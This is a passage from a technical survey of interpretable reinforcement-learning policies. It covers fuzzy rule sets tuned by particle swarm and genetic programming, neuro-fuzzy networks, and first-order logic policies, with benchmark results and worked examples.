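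A rule has D centres, D widths and one output, and all the rules share α, so a policy has

(2D + 1)C + 1

parameters. Two rules over two features need 11. The user has to choose the number of rules in advance, a restriction that later methods removed. Hein and colleagues began with as few as possible and added more until the policy did well enough.

They searched for the parameters with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a complete list of parameters, and so a complete policy, and it has a velocity that determines how the list changes at the next iteration. For each parameter x, the update is

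v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)
x ← x + v

p is the value of this parameter in the best policy the particle has reached, and g is its value in the best policy found in the particle's neighbourhood. The weight w sets how much of the previous velocity carries over, c₁ and c₂ set how strongly p and g attract the parameter, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the centre of a rule is at 0.2 with velocity 0.05, p = 0.3 and g = 0.6. If w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is 0.035 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.285, and the centre moves to 0.485.

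The algorithm arranges the particles in a ring and compares each one only with its neighbours. This slows the spread of a good result, so the other particles can explore elsewhere for longer. The algorithm also limits each step to a tenth of the search range. It needs only a score for each policy, not a gradient.

Hein and colleagues scored each policy the same way as the evolved equations, by its average return in a world model made of neural networks. The networks were small, with one to three layers of ten units, and also predicted the reward. Cart-pole balancing used 100 particles, 1,000 iterations, 1,000 starting states and runs of 100 steps, for a total of ten billion simulated steps. These would take about eight years on a real cart at 0.025 seconds per step. The largest set of recorded data, 100,000 steps, corresponds to about 42 minutes.

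### Scores on three benchmarks

Hein and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. All rewards are zero or negative, so a return closer to zero is better. The worst possible returns below follow from the run length and the discounting.

- In mountain car, each step costs 1 until the car reaches the top of the hill. Hein and colleagues used two rules and counted about −43 or better as success. A policy that never reaches the top from any start scores about −64.
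- In cart-pole balancing, each step costs 0.1, or nothing while the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the centre. If the pole falls too far or the cart runs off the track, every remaining step costs 1. They used two rules and set the success mark at −1.5. The worst possible score is about −32.
- In cart-pole swing-up, the pole can start at any angle, including hanging down. Each step costs 1 unless the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the centre. They used four rules and set the success mark at −50. The worst possible score is about −158.

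The cart-pole tasks are symmetric. If pushing right is best in some state, pushing left is best in its mirror image. Hein and colleagues therefore searched for only half the rules and obtained the others by reversing the signs of the centres and outputs. This cut the parameters from 19 to 10 for balancing and from 37 to 19 for swing-up.

For comparison, they used neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), which estimates returns with a neural network. They trained each method ten times on each data set. The "selected" policy is the one that did best in the world model, but all the scores below come from the actual benchmark dynamics.

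| Task | Recorded steps | Fuzzy, average | Fuzzy, selected | NFQ, average | NFQ, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,000 | −41.99 | −41.98 | −44.87 | −43.23 |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | −42.69 | −42.22 | −45.73 | −43.47 |
| Mountain car | 100,000 | −41.93 | −41.99 | −43.28 | −43.12 |
| Balancing | 1,000 | −14.59 | −9.03 | −1.82 | −1.35 |
| Balancing | 10,000 | −3.30 | −3.29 | −1.18 | −0.99 |
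| Balancing | 100,000 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −2.03 | −1.81 |
| Swing-up | 1,000 | −156.53 | −157.49 | −156.43 | −153.59 |
| Swing-up | 10,000 | −53.82 | −34.03 | −153.63 | −134.82 |
| Swing-up | 100,000 | −53.22 | −32.42 | −152.66 | −150.93 |

On mountain car, the fuzzy policies did slightly better than NFQ at every data size. On the balancing task, they reached the success threshold only with 100,000 steps of data. They beat NFQ at that size, but NFQ had already done better than that with 10,000 steps and got worse with more.

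In swing-up, NFQ never produced a successful policy. Hein and colleagues attribute this to the long horizon, since the pole may need several swings before any reward arrives. The selected fuzzy policies easily met the success threshold with 10,000 or more steps of data, but the average policy, at about −53, narrowly missed it. Ten times as much data hardly changed that average, so the variation probably came more from the swarm search than from the world model. An engineer would have to run the search several times and keep the best result.

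The comparison with NFQ was not quite even, because NFQ could choose only between full force left, no force and full force right, while the fuzzy policies could choose any force in between. Hein and colleagues chose NFQ because it was well known, and they did not claim to beat the best algorithms of the time.

### Exploiting errors in the world model

The poor balancing scores with little data came from the world model. In the real benchmark, a run that reaches the failure state stays there. A record of 1,000 or 10,000 random steps contains few failures, and the model's neural networks did not learn that failure is permanent. They predicted that a policy could leave the failure state and balance the pole again. The swarm search kept whatever scored well in the model, including policies that relied on this impossible recovery. NFQ avoided the problem because it learned directly from the recorded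 steps and used the model only to pick the best version of its policy.

Hein and colleagues set aside a tenth of each data set to measure the networks' errors, which is the usual check on a world model, but these errors did not clearly show when a model would produce bad policies. The best networks had about the same errors for the pole's angular velocity and the cart's velocity with 1,000 steps as with 100,000, although the policies from 1,000 steps were far worse. The error in the reward did fall sharply with more data, from 0.011 to 0.0001, and so did the error in the pole's angle, which was already tiny. With 1,000 steps, only 100 were set aside, and these probably included too few failures to show the fault. The check worked better for swing-up, where the reward error with 1,000 steps was about 5, roughly a thousand times the error with 100,000.

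Hein and colleagues found that evolved equations held up better than a neural network when moved from a world model to the real dynamics, and they credited the equations' simplicity. But simplicity was not enough in the balancing task, where the search found policies that exploited the world model even though they had only two rules and ten parameters.

The later comparison from 2020 gives a measure of how much a policy's flexibility matters. Hein and colleagues again used 10,000 recorded steps of cart-pole balancing. These are average penalties, so lower is better:

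| Method | In the world model | In the real benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Planning each action by search in the model | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural-network policy, trained by particle swarm | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Evolved equation | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Two conventional controllers | 2.03 and 2.23 | 3.04 and 3.01 |
| NFQ, selected | 2.71 | 5.4 |

Planning is the most flexible method because it can look for a new sequence of actions at every step. It had by far the best score in the model but a much worse one in reality. The penalty of the fuzzy rules rose by 0.87 between the model and reality, but the penalties of the two conventional controllers, which no swarm had optimised against the model, rose by 0.78 and 1.01. The model underestimated the penalty of every method, so the increase for the fuzzy rules is not evidence of exploitation. NFQ also did much worse than the fuzzy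 rules here, the reverse of the 2017 result for the same amount of data, so the ranking of the two methods in balancing evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Hein and colleagues suggested using world models that estimate their uncertainty, such as Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks. A search could then avoid policies that rely on uncertain predictions.

### Reading the learned rules

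For mountain car, both rules had nearly the same centre for position, so position had little influence on the action. The learned policy mostly pushed the car in the direction it was already moving, much like the two velocity rules above. It improved on this by turning round earlier on the left-hand slope, which gets the car to the top sooner. Hein and colleagues report that, given some time, they could understand the policy's output for each state they considered.

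The two balancing rules reduce to a formula, as the velocity rules did. They are mirror images, so the same cancellation gives

π(s) = tanh(αo × tanh(c₁s₁/σ₁² + c₂s₂/σ₂² + c₃s₃/σ₃² + c₄s₄/σ₄²))

The policy is a weighted sum of the four features, passed through two S-shaped functions in turn. Its ten parameters reduce to five numbers, the four weights and the product αo, so rule sets that look different can be the same policy. This probably explains a near tie in 2020, when a two-rule fuzzy policy had a penalty of 2.72 in the real benchmark and the evolved equation 6.98θ + 2θ′ + ρ + 0.94ρ′ had 2.73. Here θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and the primes mark their velocities. The rules do have an advantage when plotted, however. By plotting the rules of one of the 2017 policies, Hein and colleagues found a flaw at the edge of the track that did not show up in its test scores.

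Swing-up needs four rules, in two mirrored pairs. One rule says to push right when the cart is on the left and moving further left while the pole falls to the right. Another says to push right when the cart is between the centre and the right and the pole is hanging down. No rule describes balancing the pole upright at the centre. The policy does this by taking a weighted average of the four rules, so understanding the balancing means working through that average.

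## Learning which fuzzy rules to have

The swarm method of Hein and colleagues cannot change the number of rules or drop a feature from a rule. This limitation matters little in mountain car, where each rule has two conditions, but it is a serious problem in the industrial benchmark. There the agent observes six quantities and needs the last 30 readings of each to make up for what it cannot observe, so the state has 6 × 30 = 180 dimensions. Two rules for each of the three actions would contain 1,080 conditions and 2,169 parameters, too many for anyone to read.

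Hein, Udluft and Runkler tried two remedies in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*. The simpler one selects features before the swarm starts. For each recorded state, a planner searches the world model for the best sequence of actions and stores the first action. A method called AMIFS then ranks the features by how much information they give about the stored actions, with a penalty for repeating information from other features. An engineer builds rules from the top-ranked features, and the swarm tunes them. The engineer still has to guess how many rules to write and how many features to put in each, and the effort of trying alternatives grows exponentially with the dimensions of the task.

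### Rules as trees

The other remedy is genetic programming, which had already worked for equations. Each candidate policy is a tree. The policy at the top contains rules and the slope α, each rule contains conditions and an output number, and each condition contains a feature, a centre and a width. The search works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random trees.
2. Within each rule, remove any condition on a feature that the rule already uses.
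3. Run every policy on the world model and record its average return.
4. Build the next generation from 45% crossover, 10% mutation, 5% unchanged copies and 40% new random trees. Repeat from step 2 for 10,000 generations.
5. Use a particle swarm to retune the numbers in the best policy at each level of complexity.

Crossover swaps branches between fuzzy policies, so it could put a width where a rule belongs. Hein, Udluft and Runkler therefore gave every node a type (feature, number, condition, rule or policy) and allowed swaps only between branches of the same type. Mutation keeps the structure of a good policy but replaces its constants with random values close to the old ones. The best altered copy survives only if it performs better than the original.

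Step 2 is there for readability. Suppose a rule contains the condition "v is around 0 AND v is around 2", both with width 1. The product of the two bell curves is another bell curve, with centre 1, width 0.71 and peak 0.37. So the rule means "v is around 1", and it can never fire at more than 0.37. A reader would be unlikely to guess either fact from the words.

To measure complexity, Hein, Udluft and Runkler counted 10 for each rule, 2 for each condition, and 1 for each feature or number. A condition costs 5 in total, because it contains a feature, a centre and a width. A rule costs 11 before it has any conditions, because it also has an output number. With C rules and K conditions, a policy for one action has the complexity

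11C + 5K + 1

where the final 1 is for the slope. Two cart-pole rules that each use all four features come to 22 + 40 + 1 = 63. The weights decide whether the search prefers many short rules or a few long ones, and at these values an extra rule costs slightly more than two extra conditions. Hein, Udluft and Runkler chose the values themselves and did not check them against readers' understanding.

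The result is a Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on both score and complexity and better on one. Each run gave between 22 and 41 such policies, and the swarm then used a million evaluations on each. In total, the process took between 32 and 51 million evaluations. Hein, Udluft and Runkler used a similar number for the fixed rules, 40 million evaluations divided among four rule structures.

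### Two benchmarks, two winners

The industrial benchmark imitates the difficulties of plants such as gas and wind turbines without modelling any real one. The agent adjusts three control settings, called velocity, gain and shift. A setpoint, which the agent cannot influence, stands for outside conditions such as the load on a power station. At each step the plant consumes resources and suffers fatigue, and the reward is

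r = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Consumption and fatigue are both penalized, but they depend on the actions in opposite ways, so the agent has to find a compromise. Some effects of the actions are random and some are delayed. Hein, Udluft and Runkler recorded 100,000 steps under random actions and trained two recurrent networks on them, one to predict consumption and one to predict fatigue.

The fixed rule sets had two rules per action, and each rule used the top one, two, three or four features from the ranking. Their complexities were 99, 129, 159 and 189. The rules needed at least two features each, which meant a complexity of 129, to reach a return of about −5,700 in the world model. Genetic programming reached −5,635 at a complexity of 94.

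The gain in return is small. With the discount factor of 0.97 and runs of 100 steps, it lowers the average cost per step from about 179.5 to 177.5. The gain in size is larger than the two complexities suggest. If each action has its own slope, as in the fixed structures, only one combination gives 94, namely six rules with five conditions between them:

6 × 11 + 5 × 5 + 3 = 94

The fixed policy at 129 also has six rules, but twelve conditions. At least one of the evolved rules must have no condition, so it applies fully in every state and acts as a default. The fixed policy at 99 has one more condition than the evolved policy but still fell short of −5,700. This suggests that the choice of features mattered more than their number, so a better ranking method might have narrowed the gap.

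Cart-pole swing-up gave the opposite result. All four features matter there, so the swarm had none to select and could use its whole search for tuning. The best evolved policy with a complexity of 63 or less had a penalty of 48.88 in the world model, while the fixed rules had a median penalty of 47.05. Both count as success. Genetic programming could have found the same two rules, but it had to search a far larger space. Even at complexities up to 300, it never beat the fixed rules in the world model.

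On the real benchmark dynamics, however, some evolved policies did better than the fixed ones. Hein, Udluft and Runkler suspect that the swarm had fitted the fixed rules to errors in the world model. This is plausible because each set of fixed rules received ten million evaluations, used only for tuning, while each evolved policy received only one million.

Other evolutionary methods also trade score against size. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) ran its method, Fuzzy MoCoCo, thirty times on mountain car, and each run produced a front of policies. The paper omits comparisons with other learning methods for lack of space, so it can show how score varies with complexity but not whether the search is worth the effort.

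### Building rules around the data

Evolutionary methods test rule sets and discard the bad ones. One can also build the rules directly from the states the agent meets. Huang, Angelov and Yin (2020), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Empirical Fuzzy Sets*, objected that earlier methods fixed the policy once training ended, so the user had to retrain all the parameters if the environment changed. Their agent learns after every step and needs no world model.

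It has two parts. A value estimator divides the space of states and actions into a grid and attaches one fuzzy rule to each node:

IF the state and action are close to this node THEN the value is C

Closeness depends on the distance d from the node:

closeness = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

In a three-dimensional grid with steps of 1, σ is 0.5, so a point half a step from a node has a closeness of 0.5. The estimator divides each node's closeness by the sum over all nodes and uses the results as weights to average the nodes' values. It then compares candidate actions, some spread over the whole range and some close to the action the policy currently favours, and recommends the one with the highest estimated value.

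The second part is the policy, which learns from these recommendations. It groups similar samples into "data clouds", each with a typical case at its centre and a radius. It starts a new cloud when a sample does not fit the existing ones, so nobody has to set the number of clouds in advance. The rules compare the present state with these typical cases instead of testing features one by one, such as whether the velocity is high.

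Huang and colleagues call a policy interpretable if people can see how states lead to actions, and can add their own knowledge or edit the result. They tested the agent in simulation on mountain car, a continuous gridworld, positioning a pendulum and controlling the level in a tank. The method scales poorly because it relies on a grid. With ten nodes per dimension, mountain car already needs 1,000 value rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the agent learns continuously, the reader also has to reread the rules whenever the policy changes.

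In some settings the agent cannot experiment at all, and no simulator exists either. Hostetter, Abdelshiheed and colleagues (2023), in *A Self-Organizing Neuro-Fuzzy Q-Network*, had a tutoring system for university students in mind. They build a neuro-fuzzy network, a fuzzy rule set arranged as a neural network so that gradient methods can tune it, from recorded data alone:

1. Go through the recorded values of each feature. If a value belongs strongly enough to an existing fuzzy set, do nothing. If it does not, create a new set centred on that value and adjust the widths of its neighbours, so that the sets stay distinct.
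2. Group similar states into clusters. A distance threshold limits the size of a cluster, so a larger threshold gives fewer clusters and in the end fewer rules.
3. Turn the centre of each cluster into a rule by choosing, for every feature, the fuzzy set to which the centre belongs most strongly. Delete duplicate rules.
4. Learn the value of each action in each rule with a cautious form of fuzzy Q-learning. An agent that cannot experiment never finds out that it has overrated an action the records seldom contain, so the method guards against high estimates.

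Without step 2, the number of rules could grow in proportion to the amount of data. Hostetter and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole and, in a real classroom, against a teaching policy designed by an expert. They report that its policies are more effective and more interpretable than deep networks.

The method determines the number of rules but does not select features, so every rule has a condition on every feature. It also places the rules before learning anything about rewards, so they go where the recorded states differ from one another, which may not be where the choice of action matters most.

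### Choosing conditions by gradient descent

Hostetter and Chi (2025), in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, criticise this kind of pipeline themselves, because building the rules first and tuning them afterwards commits the network too early to a structure that may be poor. They also reject two ways of obtaining rules from a trained network. Distillation usually gives only an approximation. Some models can be converted exactly into fuzzy rules, but the number of rules may grow exponentially and their meaning may stay obscure.

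Hostetter and Chi instead learn the conditions and the numbers together. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change a little at a time, but a condition is either part of a rule or not, so they give every possible condition a weight. If the feature "temperature" has the fuzzy sets "cold" and "hot", a rule has one weight for each and uses the set with the larger weight. Training gradually shifts the weights to increase the return, and the rule changes when the weight for "hot" becomes larger than the weight for "cold". Adding random noise to the weights makes the network try other conditions during training, which helped in six of the seven tasks. If an observation fits none of the existing fuzzy sets, the network adds a new one, either immediately or after several batches of data.

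The tasks come from the video game *DOOM*. An image-processing network turns each frame into 1,600 features, and the fuzzy rules use these to choose an action. Hostetter and Chi compared the rules with an ordinary neural network in the same position. Higher scores are better:

| Scenario | Fuzzy rules | Score with fuzzy rules | Score with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a still target with a pistol | 192 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
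| Shooting a still target with a rocket | 256 | 37.2 | 58.4 |
| Shooting a moving target with a rocket | 256 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Holding a line against attackers | 64 | 25.4 | 27.24 |
| Defending the centre of a room | 128 | 16.6 | 17.92 |
| Dodging fireballs | 192 | 521 | 481.1 |
| Gathering health packs | 256 | 1,992 | 2,100 |

Only the difference for the still target with a rocket was statistically significant. Each score is an average over just 25 episodes, which is too few to show that the two are equal. Each score also comes from the best of many trials with different settings. When Hostetter and Chi grouped trials with similar settings, even the best group for defending the centre averaged 10.2, and the best group for the still target with a rocket averaged −17.8.

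The 1,600 features cause a numerical problem that two or four features do not. A rule's firing strength is the product of its conditions' memberships, so if all 1,600 memberships are 0.99, the rule fires at only 0.0000001. If a second rule's memberships are all 0.98, the first rule fires about 11 million times as strongly and determines the action alone. One known remedy is to average the logarithms of the memberships instead of adding them. The two rules then fire at 0.99 and 0.98, so they are nearly indistinguishable. Hostetter and Chi rescale the firing strengths to widen the difference again, which helped in three tasks.

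Hostetter and Chi also tried to make the decisions easier to follow. In a normal fuzzy system, every rule has some influence, however slight. They used a weighting that sets weak rules to exactly zero, so that perhaps three of the 256 rules are active at a time. In three of the seven tasks, mostly the easier ones, the best fuzzy network used this weighting. Even three rules are a lot to read, because each specifies a fuzzy set for each of 1,600 features, and its conclusion is a weighted sum of the same features. The features have no names because they are the outputs of an image network. Hostetter and Chi did not test whether anyone could understand the rules.

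### Neural networks inside fuzzy policies

Unnamed features can appear even in tasks whose original features have names. Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025), in *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a fuzzy policy for cart-pole with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO improves a policy in small steps by removing the incentive for large changes. With the setting they used, if the policy takes a good action with probability 0.5, PPO gives no incentive to raise that probability above 0.6 in one round of training.

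All four training runs reached the maximum return of 500 within 20,000 to 40,000 updates. Two runs fluctuated again at around 50,000, and all four held the maximum only by 100,000, although Shankar and colleagues claim in their abstract that variance was zero after 20,000. They conclude that PPO is more stable than deep Q-learning, which earlier work had used to train the same kind of policy. They took the Q-learning results from that work rather than rerunning the experiments.

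The policy's fuzzy rules have 16 membership functions and use only the 127 features that a neural network computes from the original four, which include the angle of the pole and the position of the cart. The cart-pole formula of Guo and colleagues has just two terms and uses the original features, so a reader would not need tools to explain it. Shankar and colleagues did not test readability either. They plan to use SHAP or LIME, two tools for explaining opaque models, to find out which rules lead to which actions and how many rules the policy needs.

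In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, Ishihara keeps the named features and puts the neural networks inside the membership functions. The task is to follow another car. The gap between the cars has to reach a target range within 80 seconds and stay there until second 110. With two descriptions of the gap, two of the speed and five possible responses, there are 20 possible rules. Ishihara switched on four by hand:

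IF the gap is long AND the speed is fast THEN do nothing
IF the gap is long AND the speed is slow THEN accelerate hard
IF the gap is short AND the speed is fast THEN brake hard
IF the gap is short AND the speed is slow THEN do nothing

These rules are easy to read, but how the car drives depends on what "long", "short", "fast" and "slow" mean. Each word is defined by a separate neural network with 120 hidden units, and the four networks together have more than 2,000 weights. The training equations rely on membership in "long" rising and membership in "short" falling as the gap grows, but networks of this kind do not guarantee this. To know when the car will brake, a reader would have to plot the membership functions, which also depend on the target range and the speed of the car in front.

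The agent also learns its reward, whereas other fuzzy methods require someone to write it. Ishihara drove the simulated car by hand to produce one successful run for each of 580 training problems. A discriminator learns to tell these runs from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward when its driving is closer to the demonstrations. Ishihara built the discriminator from the policy's membership functions, so a single update improves both.

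Over 20 training runs, the agent solved an average of 98.1% of the training problems. An earlier version with a handwritten reward had solved 98.3%, and a version with a separate discriminator solved 72.1% and needed about 15 times as much training. In all 20 runs, the agent also solved all 722 new problems. These were easier in one respect, because none began with the agent's car as much as 50 km/h faster than the car in front, the situation in which most of the training collisions happened.

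## Logical rules as policies

Ishihara's four rules for following a car refer to one gap and one speed. With five cars on the road, an engineer would have to add features and rules for each car. First-order rules avoid this because their variables can stand for any car.

### Predicates, atoms and clauses

A predicate names a property or a relation, such as "top" or "on". Applying it to objects or variables gives an atom. For example, on(a, b) means block a stands on block b, and on(X, b) means some object X stands on block b. An atom without variables is called ground, and it is either true or false in a given state. A clause is a rule with one atom as its conclusion, the head, and a list of atoms as its conditions, the body. The earlier first-order rule for taking stacks apart, move(X, table) ← on(X, Y), clear(X), is a clause.

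A propositional rule has no variables and tests fixed facts, such as "block a is on block b". Taking stacks apart would therefore require a separate rule for every possible pair of a block and the block it stands on, or 12 rules for four blocks and 90 for ten. Saulières describes a policy from 2021 made of logical clauses learned by a Tsetlin machine, a rule-learning alternative to a neural network. The policy needs so many clauses that it becomes hard to interpret.

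Two rules may apply in the same state and recommend different actions. In a decision list, the agent takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. Each rule therefore takes effect only when the conditions of all the rules above it are false, so a reader has to know those rules to understand it. Most of the methods below instead leave their rules unordered, give every action a score and turn the scores into probabilities.

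### Learning clauses by gradient descent

Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens founded this line of work in 2001 with *Relational reinforcement learning*. Their agent learned first-order rules for simple block-moving tasks without knowing beforehand how its actions would change the blocks. Jiang and Luo say that the method produced readable rules that carried over to new problems, but that it scaled poorly. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, say that the early methods also handled noisy data badly.

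The early methods searched through symbolic policies directly. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (NLRL), the 2019 method of Jiang and Luo, instead trains weights on candidate clauses, much as Hostetter and Chi do with fuzzy conditions. It adapts differentiable inductive logic programming, which learns clauses from examples of true and false conclusions. A reinforcement learning agent has no such examples, so NLRL learns from rewards:

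1. Describe the state by a vector of truth values between 0 and 1, with one entry for every ground atom. Observed facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0.
2. Generate candidate clauses from templates. A template fixes how many arguments the head has, how many extra variables the body may contain, and whether the body may use invented predicates, which are helper concepts that the agent has to define for itself.
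3. Give each candidate a trainable parameter θ. A softmax function turns the parameters into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, three candidates with parameters 2, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. Apply all the candidates to the truth values, each in proportion to its weight. Repeat this several times, so that the conclusions of one round can serve as conditions in the next.
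5. Convert the truth values of the action atoms into probabilities and draw an action.
6. Adjust the parameters by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected.

The number of candidate rule bodies grows quickly with the number of variables. The predicates "on" and "top" with the variables X and Y give six atoms and 15 bodies of two different atoms. A third variable raises this to 12 atoms and 66 bodies.

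One round of deduction computes

new truth values = observed facts + w₁h₁(e) + w₂h₂(e) + …

where e is the current vector, h₁(e) is what the first candidate alone would conclude from it, and w₁ is that candidate's weight. If a predicate has more than one clause, NLRL combines their results a and b as a + b − ab, which never exceeds 1. For "and", it multiplies truth values, as in one of Zadeh's definitions. These are the operations of fuzzy logic. The published rules look crisp, but the agent computes with degrees of truth throughout training, and usually afterwards as well.

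### A deduction by hand

In the task STACK, four blocks a, b, c and d lie scattered on the floor, and the agent has to pile them into one column. It can move only the top block of a column. Each step costs 0.02, and completing the column earns 1. With four blocks and the floor there are 25 ground atoms of the form move(X, Y), including impossible ones such as move(floor, a), which have no effect. NLRL learned these clauses:

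| Weight | Clause |
|---|---|
| 0.964 | pred1(X, Y) ← on(X, Z), top(Y) |
| 0.970 | pred2(X) ← on(X, Y), isFloor(Y) |
| 0.960 | pred3(X) ← on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X) |
| 0.923 | pred4(X, Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y, X) |
| 0.903 | move(X, Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y) |

Suppose that a, b and c already form a column with c on top, and d is still on the floor. The right action is move(d, c). Ignoring the candidates that share the small remaining weights, the deduction runs as follows:

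- pred1(b, c) = 0.964, because b stands on something and c is a top block. For the same reason, pred1(c, d) = 0.964.
- pred2(d) = 0.970, because d is on the floor.
- pred3(c) = 0.960 × 0.964 = 0.925. This predicate picks out the top of a column at least two blocks high.
- pred4(d, c) = 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 = 0.863. This predicate mainly marks d as a block that the agent can pick up from the floor.
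- move(d, c) = 0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863 = 0.721.

The clauses support no other move here. NLRL divides the remaining 0.279 of probability evenly among all 25 actions, which adds 0.011 to each, so the agent chooses move(d, c) with probability 0.732. If the truth values of the actions add up to more than 1, NLRL instead divides each by the total.

Jiang and Luo consider this conversion crucial. If NLRL always divided by the total, move(d, c) would have a probability of 1 even at a truth value of 0.1, because every other action has a truth value of 0. Training would then not push the weights towards 1, and in practice this produced what they call "tricky policies". Under their scheme, low weights reduce the agent's reward because they lead to random moves.

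The policy moves a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. Jiang and Luo point out that it gives no guidance when all the blocks are on the floor, which is how every training run begins. The agent then moves at random, and only 12 of the 25 actions change anything, so the first move takes about 2.1 tries on average. The last takes about 1.4. The 1.5 wasted steps lower the return by 0.03, which accounts for the gap between the agent's average of 0.910 and the best possible return of 0.940.

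### Larger problems

Jiang and Luo also trained agents to take a column apart (UNSTACK), to place one particular block on another (ON), and to walk round a cliff on a grid. In the windy version of the last task, each step has a 10% chance of blowing the agent downwards. They then enlarged the problems without retraining and compared NLRL with a small neural network. These are average returns:

| Task | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
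|---|---|---|---|
| STACK, 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| STACK, 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| UNSTACK, 4 blocks (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| ON, 4 blocks (training) | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| ON, 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff, 5 × 5 (training) | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Cliff, 7 × 7 | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
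| Windy cliff, 5 × 5 (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, 7 × 7 | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The rules clearly carry over to larger problems, although less well when there is wind, but the comparison with the network overstates their advantage. The network started every training run in the same state, so it could succeed by memorising one route, and its inputs for a fifth, sixth and seventh block were always zero during training. When Jiang and Luo changed only the starting position on the windy cliff, the network scored higher than NLRL from all three new positions, for example 0.836 to 0.726 from the top left.

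The rules for the cliff also conflict. One is to go right whenever the agent is above the bottom row, and another is to go down at the right edge. Both apply at the right edge, so the agent walks into the wall on roughly half of its steps there. This lowers its score only a little in training, where the agent needs just one step down, but more when it starts at the top right, where it scored 0.809 out of a possible 0.920. A decision list with the "down" rule first would remove the conflict without changing either rule.

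### What is learned and what is given

NLRL needs a weight for every combination of atoms that a template allows. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on individual predicates instead. A unit for "and" takes two weighted averages of all the available predicates and multiplies them:

(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …) × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)

If training raises w₃ and v₅ to 1, the unit computes "P₃ and P₅". Twenty predicates form 190 possible pairs, but the unit needs only 40 weights. Other units compute "or", "not", "for some object" and "for all objects", and each layer's results become predicates for the next. When Zimmer and colleagues tested both methods on sorting, NLRL ran out of memory on lists of 50 items, while their own method sorted every one.

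Hazra and De Raedt train a neural network to generate the rules. For each action, the network gives every possible atom a probability of belonging to the rule's body. The rules do not depend on the current state, so readers don't have to interpret the network. The probabilities also weight the atoms in a different fuzzy "and", which adds the n values and subtracts n − 1. Two true atoms with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, while multiplication would give 0.56.

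Their method learned two rules for putting one block on another:

move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)
move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)

The first rule clears blocks away and the second makes the final move. To read the first correctly, readers need to know that Hazra and De Raedt require different variables to stand for different objects. Since Y is the floor, Z must be a block, so the rule applies only to blocks that stand on other blocks. Under the usual convention, it would also allow pointless moves from the floor to the floor.

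A user can also supply background knowledge to keep the rules short. For example, if X is less than Y and Y is less than Z, the condition "X is less than Z" is redundant, and training penalises rules that include it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (Kimura, Ono and colleagues, 2021) applied logical rules to text games in which the agent searches connected rooms for a coin. It used a Logical Neural Network, whose units are logical operations. Several "and" units feed one "or" unit, and training sets the connection weights. A separate program turns the text into 26 logical inputs, such as whether there is an exit to the north and whether the agent has already gone that way. The network learned a standard way to explore a maze, in which the agent takes exits it has not tried and goes back the way it came once it has tried them all.

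On the hardest unseen games, these rules reached an average reward of 1.00 after 2,000 rounds of training. An ordinary neural network with the same 26 inputs reached 0.97, and a network that read the raw text reached 0.04. Nearly all of the final advantage over raw text therefore came from the inputs. The logical structure mainly made learning faster. After 100 rounds, the rules scored 0.95 and the ordinary network 0.19.

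Template methods have trouble with video games, which contain many objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses a neural network that already plays well to narrow the search for rules. NUDGE starts from general rules and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps the rules whose action probabilities agree best with the network's in recorded states. It then trains the rules' weights to increase the return, so imitation determines only which rules are available. In the game Loot, where the agent has to match keys to chests, eight rules from a guided search did better than 40 from an unguided one.

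NUDGE also beat a standard deep method on the Atari game Asterix and matched it on Freeway, taking a list of objects as input instead of pixels. But an expert supervised the rule set for those two games, so the results do not show how well the guided search works.

All of these methods depend on things that people supply:

| Method | Supplied by people | Larger or changed problems |
|---|---|---|
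| Jiang and Luo | Predicates, rule templates | From 4 to 7 blocks |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Predicates, size of the network | From lists of up to 15 items to lists of 50 |
| Hazra and De Raedt | Predicates, optional background knowledge | Other goal blocks, up to 10 blocks |
| Kimura and colleagues | 26 logical inputs | From a coin 5 steps away to one 25 steps away |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Object lists, predicates and their definitions, a trained network | From 1 enemy to 5 |

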